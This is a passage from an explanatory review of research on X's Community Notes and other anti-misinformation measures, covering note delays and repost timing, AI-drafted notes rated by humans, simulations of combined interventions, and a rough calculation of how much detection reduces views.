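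Views fell much less than reposts, by 13.5 per cent after the note and 5.5 per cent in total. People who see a note are reluctant to repost, but X still shows the post to many people. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts noted more than 47 hours after publication got 13.6 per cent more new views and 27 per cent more new replies than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to forgotten posts.

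Notes also lead people to delete posts. X displays a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just under and just over that line. These posts should be much alike, so a sudden jump in deletions at the line is good evidence that displaying the note caused it. The odds of deletion were 94.3 per cent higher with a displayed note. But the effect may not last beyond the post, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). Cage and colleagues did find better behaviour afterwards on Facebook, where repeat offenders faced penalties as well as embarrassment.

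### Most reposts come before the note

Delay explains the difference between the 61 per cent effect and the 15 per cent effect. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the typical displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but the average noted post had received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours.

Slaughter and colleagues divided their posts into four equal groups by how quickly they received a note. The last column shows the share of reposts that were still to come when the note appeared, calculated by dividing the total effect by the effect after the note.

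| Time from post to note | Reposts after the note | All reposts | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% | 2% |

The notes were about equally effective in the first three groups, but each successive group had fewer reposts left to prevent. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, the notes would have prevented 52.3 per cent of reposts instead of 14.9 per cent.

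For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9 per cent of the notes.

These delays help to explain why two findings seem to conflict. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared tweets from before and after X made the feature available worldwide, and found no detectable fall in engagement with misleading tweets. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls it curious that largely the same researchers later reported a reduction of about 61 per cent. The two studies measured different things. About 17 per cent of the posts studied by Slaughter and colleagues got a displayed note, and those posts lost 11.6 per cent of their reposts. If all the posts had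 equal reach, that would be a reduction of 2 per cent across all posts with a proposed note. A before-and-after comparison would easily miss such a small change.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes on X. People still decide which notes appear by rating them. The largest system belongs to X's owner, SpaceXAI, whose staff describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

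The system includes something very close to a check-worthiness ranking. X's users request notes, or ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and these requests put posts into feeds of different sizes. A model then predicts which posts will end up with a note that raters find helpful, using the text, the author's record and how fast the post is spreading. This is information that the CheckThat! systems never had. In four weeks of June 2026 the largest feed went through these stages:

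| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed by the ranking model | 116,649 |
| AI drafted a note | 76,787 |
| AI submitted a note | 8,981 |
| Raters found the note helpful | 946 |

Before the ranking model filtered it, the feed contained 73.4 per cent of the posts on which people had written a helpful note; afterwards it contained 55.8 per cent. The model removed 83 per cent of the feed, including about a quarter of its posts with helpful notes, which makes it a useful filter for a system with limited capacity.

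With this label, the model learns to find posts on which people of different politics will agree about a correction, so a damaging false claim that divides them sharply may never qualify. Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis of a similar worry that Meta's notes leave the most important claims, especially polarising ones, uncorrected.

SpaceXAI's writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters found helpful. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60 per cent of the time. Over the first year of AI writing, the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 per cent. Miller and colleagues describe the AI's work as additional to that of human writers, partly because 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes. Some of those posts would presumably have received a human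 note without the AI, so the true addition is probably smaller.

Greater speed should reduce spread, but Miller and colleagues do not estimate by how much. They report that half the posts were already more than three hours old when they entered the largest feed, and that a note then needs about ten ratings before it can appear. X therefore seems unable to meet the two-hour target in Chuai and colleagues' simulation for most posts unless it detects them without waiting for users to complain.

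In an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, more steeply on the right.

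X displayed 13.1 per cent of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when an AI and a human both wrote notes on the same post, the human's note came first 66 per cent of the time. Later notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores under the algorithm. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes had significantly higher helpfulness scores. A slightly larger share of them would also have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance.

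A note can be rated helpful without being accurate. Raters who like a neutral tone and a respectable link may approve a note without opening the link. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of a sample of COVID-19 notes entirely accurate, but the study appeared in 2024, before AI began writing notes, and covers a subject with good official sources. Li and Bakker's AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

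*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a mixed method that X has also tried. An experienced contributor flags a post, a language model drafts a note, and raters suggest changes that the model can use to revise it. Once raters have judged a note helpful, the system rarely replaces it unless the note turns out to be inaccurate.

### Simulating several measures at once

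A platform could combine notes with downranking, account bans and prompts to think before sharing. Nobody outside the companies can test that combination experimentally, so Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated it in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They began with 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of false or misleading stories during the 2020 American election. Their model, adapted from models of infectious disease, assumes that a story spreads faster when accounts with many followers post about it, and that interest fades with time. They fitted the model to each burst, then changed it to represent an intervention and ran it again.

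| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every post on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove every post on the story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce the story's virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce individual sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% |

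Small changes have large effects in the model because they compound. If each person is 10 per cent less likely to share a story, fewer people see it, and fewer still can share it. Real platforms may not match the model, since people can move to screenshots or other sites. Only 40 per cent of the tweets about a typical story came in its largest burst, and the model doesn't cover the smaller bursts and quieter periods well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that banning 1,504 accounts reduced engagement by 30 per cent, but this figure lies outside the interval they give for it, 10.2 to 22.7.

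The modest combination depends very little on finding false content quickly. After two hours, it reduces the virality of only 5 per cent of stories, and it later removes a fifth of those. Even if it eliminated the whole 5 per cent, total spread would fall by about the same share, unless the platform happened to choose the biggest stories. Most of the 53.3 per cent reduction must therefore come from the prompts and the account bans. The bans require someone to establish which stories were false, but that can happen weeks later.

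### Which results test the classifier

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what a label, a penalty or a removal does once a verdict exists, so it doesn't test whether automated detection reduces spread. Cage and colleagues studied stories that journalists had discussed at a meeting. Slaughter and colleagues and Chuai and colleagues both studied notes from before AI writers joined, and measured what happened after raters had approved them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation used stories that dozens of analysts had already identified, and another simulation, *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, used articles that fact-checkers had already rated false.

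Miller and colleagues come closest to testing a classifier, since they report what their ranking model keeps and discards. But they count notes and don't measure the spread of false posts. The effect of Meta's detection software is even harder to isolate, because Cage and colleagues' 8 per cent figure combines the effects of the journalists' choice of stories, the search for copies, the labels and the downranking.

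X could measure the effect of the ranking fairly easily. It could randomly choose half of the stories that its model scores highly, hide their scores from the note-writing system, and return those posts to the ordinary queue. It could then compare the total views of the two halves. It should divide the sample by story instead of by post, because a note on one copy can affect the others. On newer versions of X, a note on a picture or link also appears automatically on other posts that contain it.

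### Multiplying the chain

Until somebody runs such a test, a rough calculation can show how the stages combine. In an invented example, a classifier flags 60 per cent of false posts and the platform acts on 70 per cent of those. Half of each post's views are still to come at that point, and the action halves them. The reduction in all views of false posts is

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.105,

or about 10 per cent, although no single stage sounds like a failure. The next table improves one stage at a time to its maximum.

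| Change | Reduction in views |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| The platform acts on every flagged post | 15% |
| The classifier flags every false post | 17.5% |
| The platform acts before anyone has seen the post | 21% |
| The action removes all remaining views | 21% |

Even a perfect classifier would leave more than four-fifths of the views in place. Platforms have the most room to improve by acting sooner and more strongly, and the real figures vary most for the strength of the action. The reduction in the example would be 17 per cent with the 80 per cent cut that Facebook claimed in 2018, but under 3 per cent with the 13.5 per cent fall in later views that Slaughter and colleagues measured for notes. A label that doesn't change how widely a post is distributed can't do much to reduce its views, however accurate the classifier.

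The multiplication is only correct if all false posts have the same reach, but their reach varies. Suppose there are 100 false posts, one of which gets half of all the views, and the platform acts on 42 of them, the same 42 per cent as before. Total views fall by about 18 per cent if the most-viewed post is among the 42, and by about 5 per cent if it isn't.
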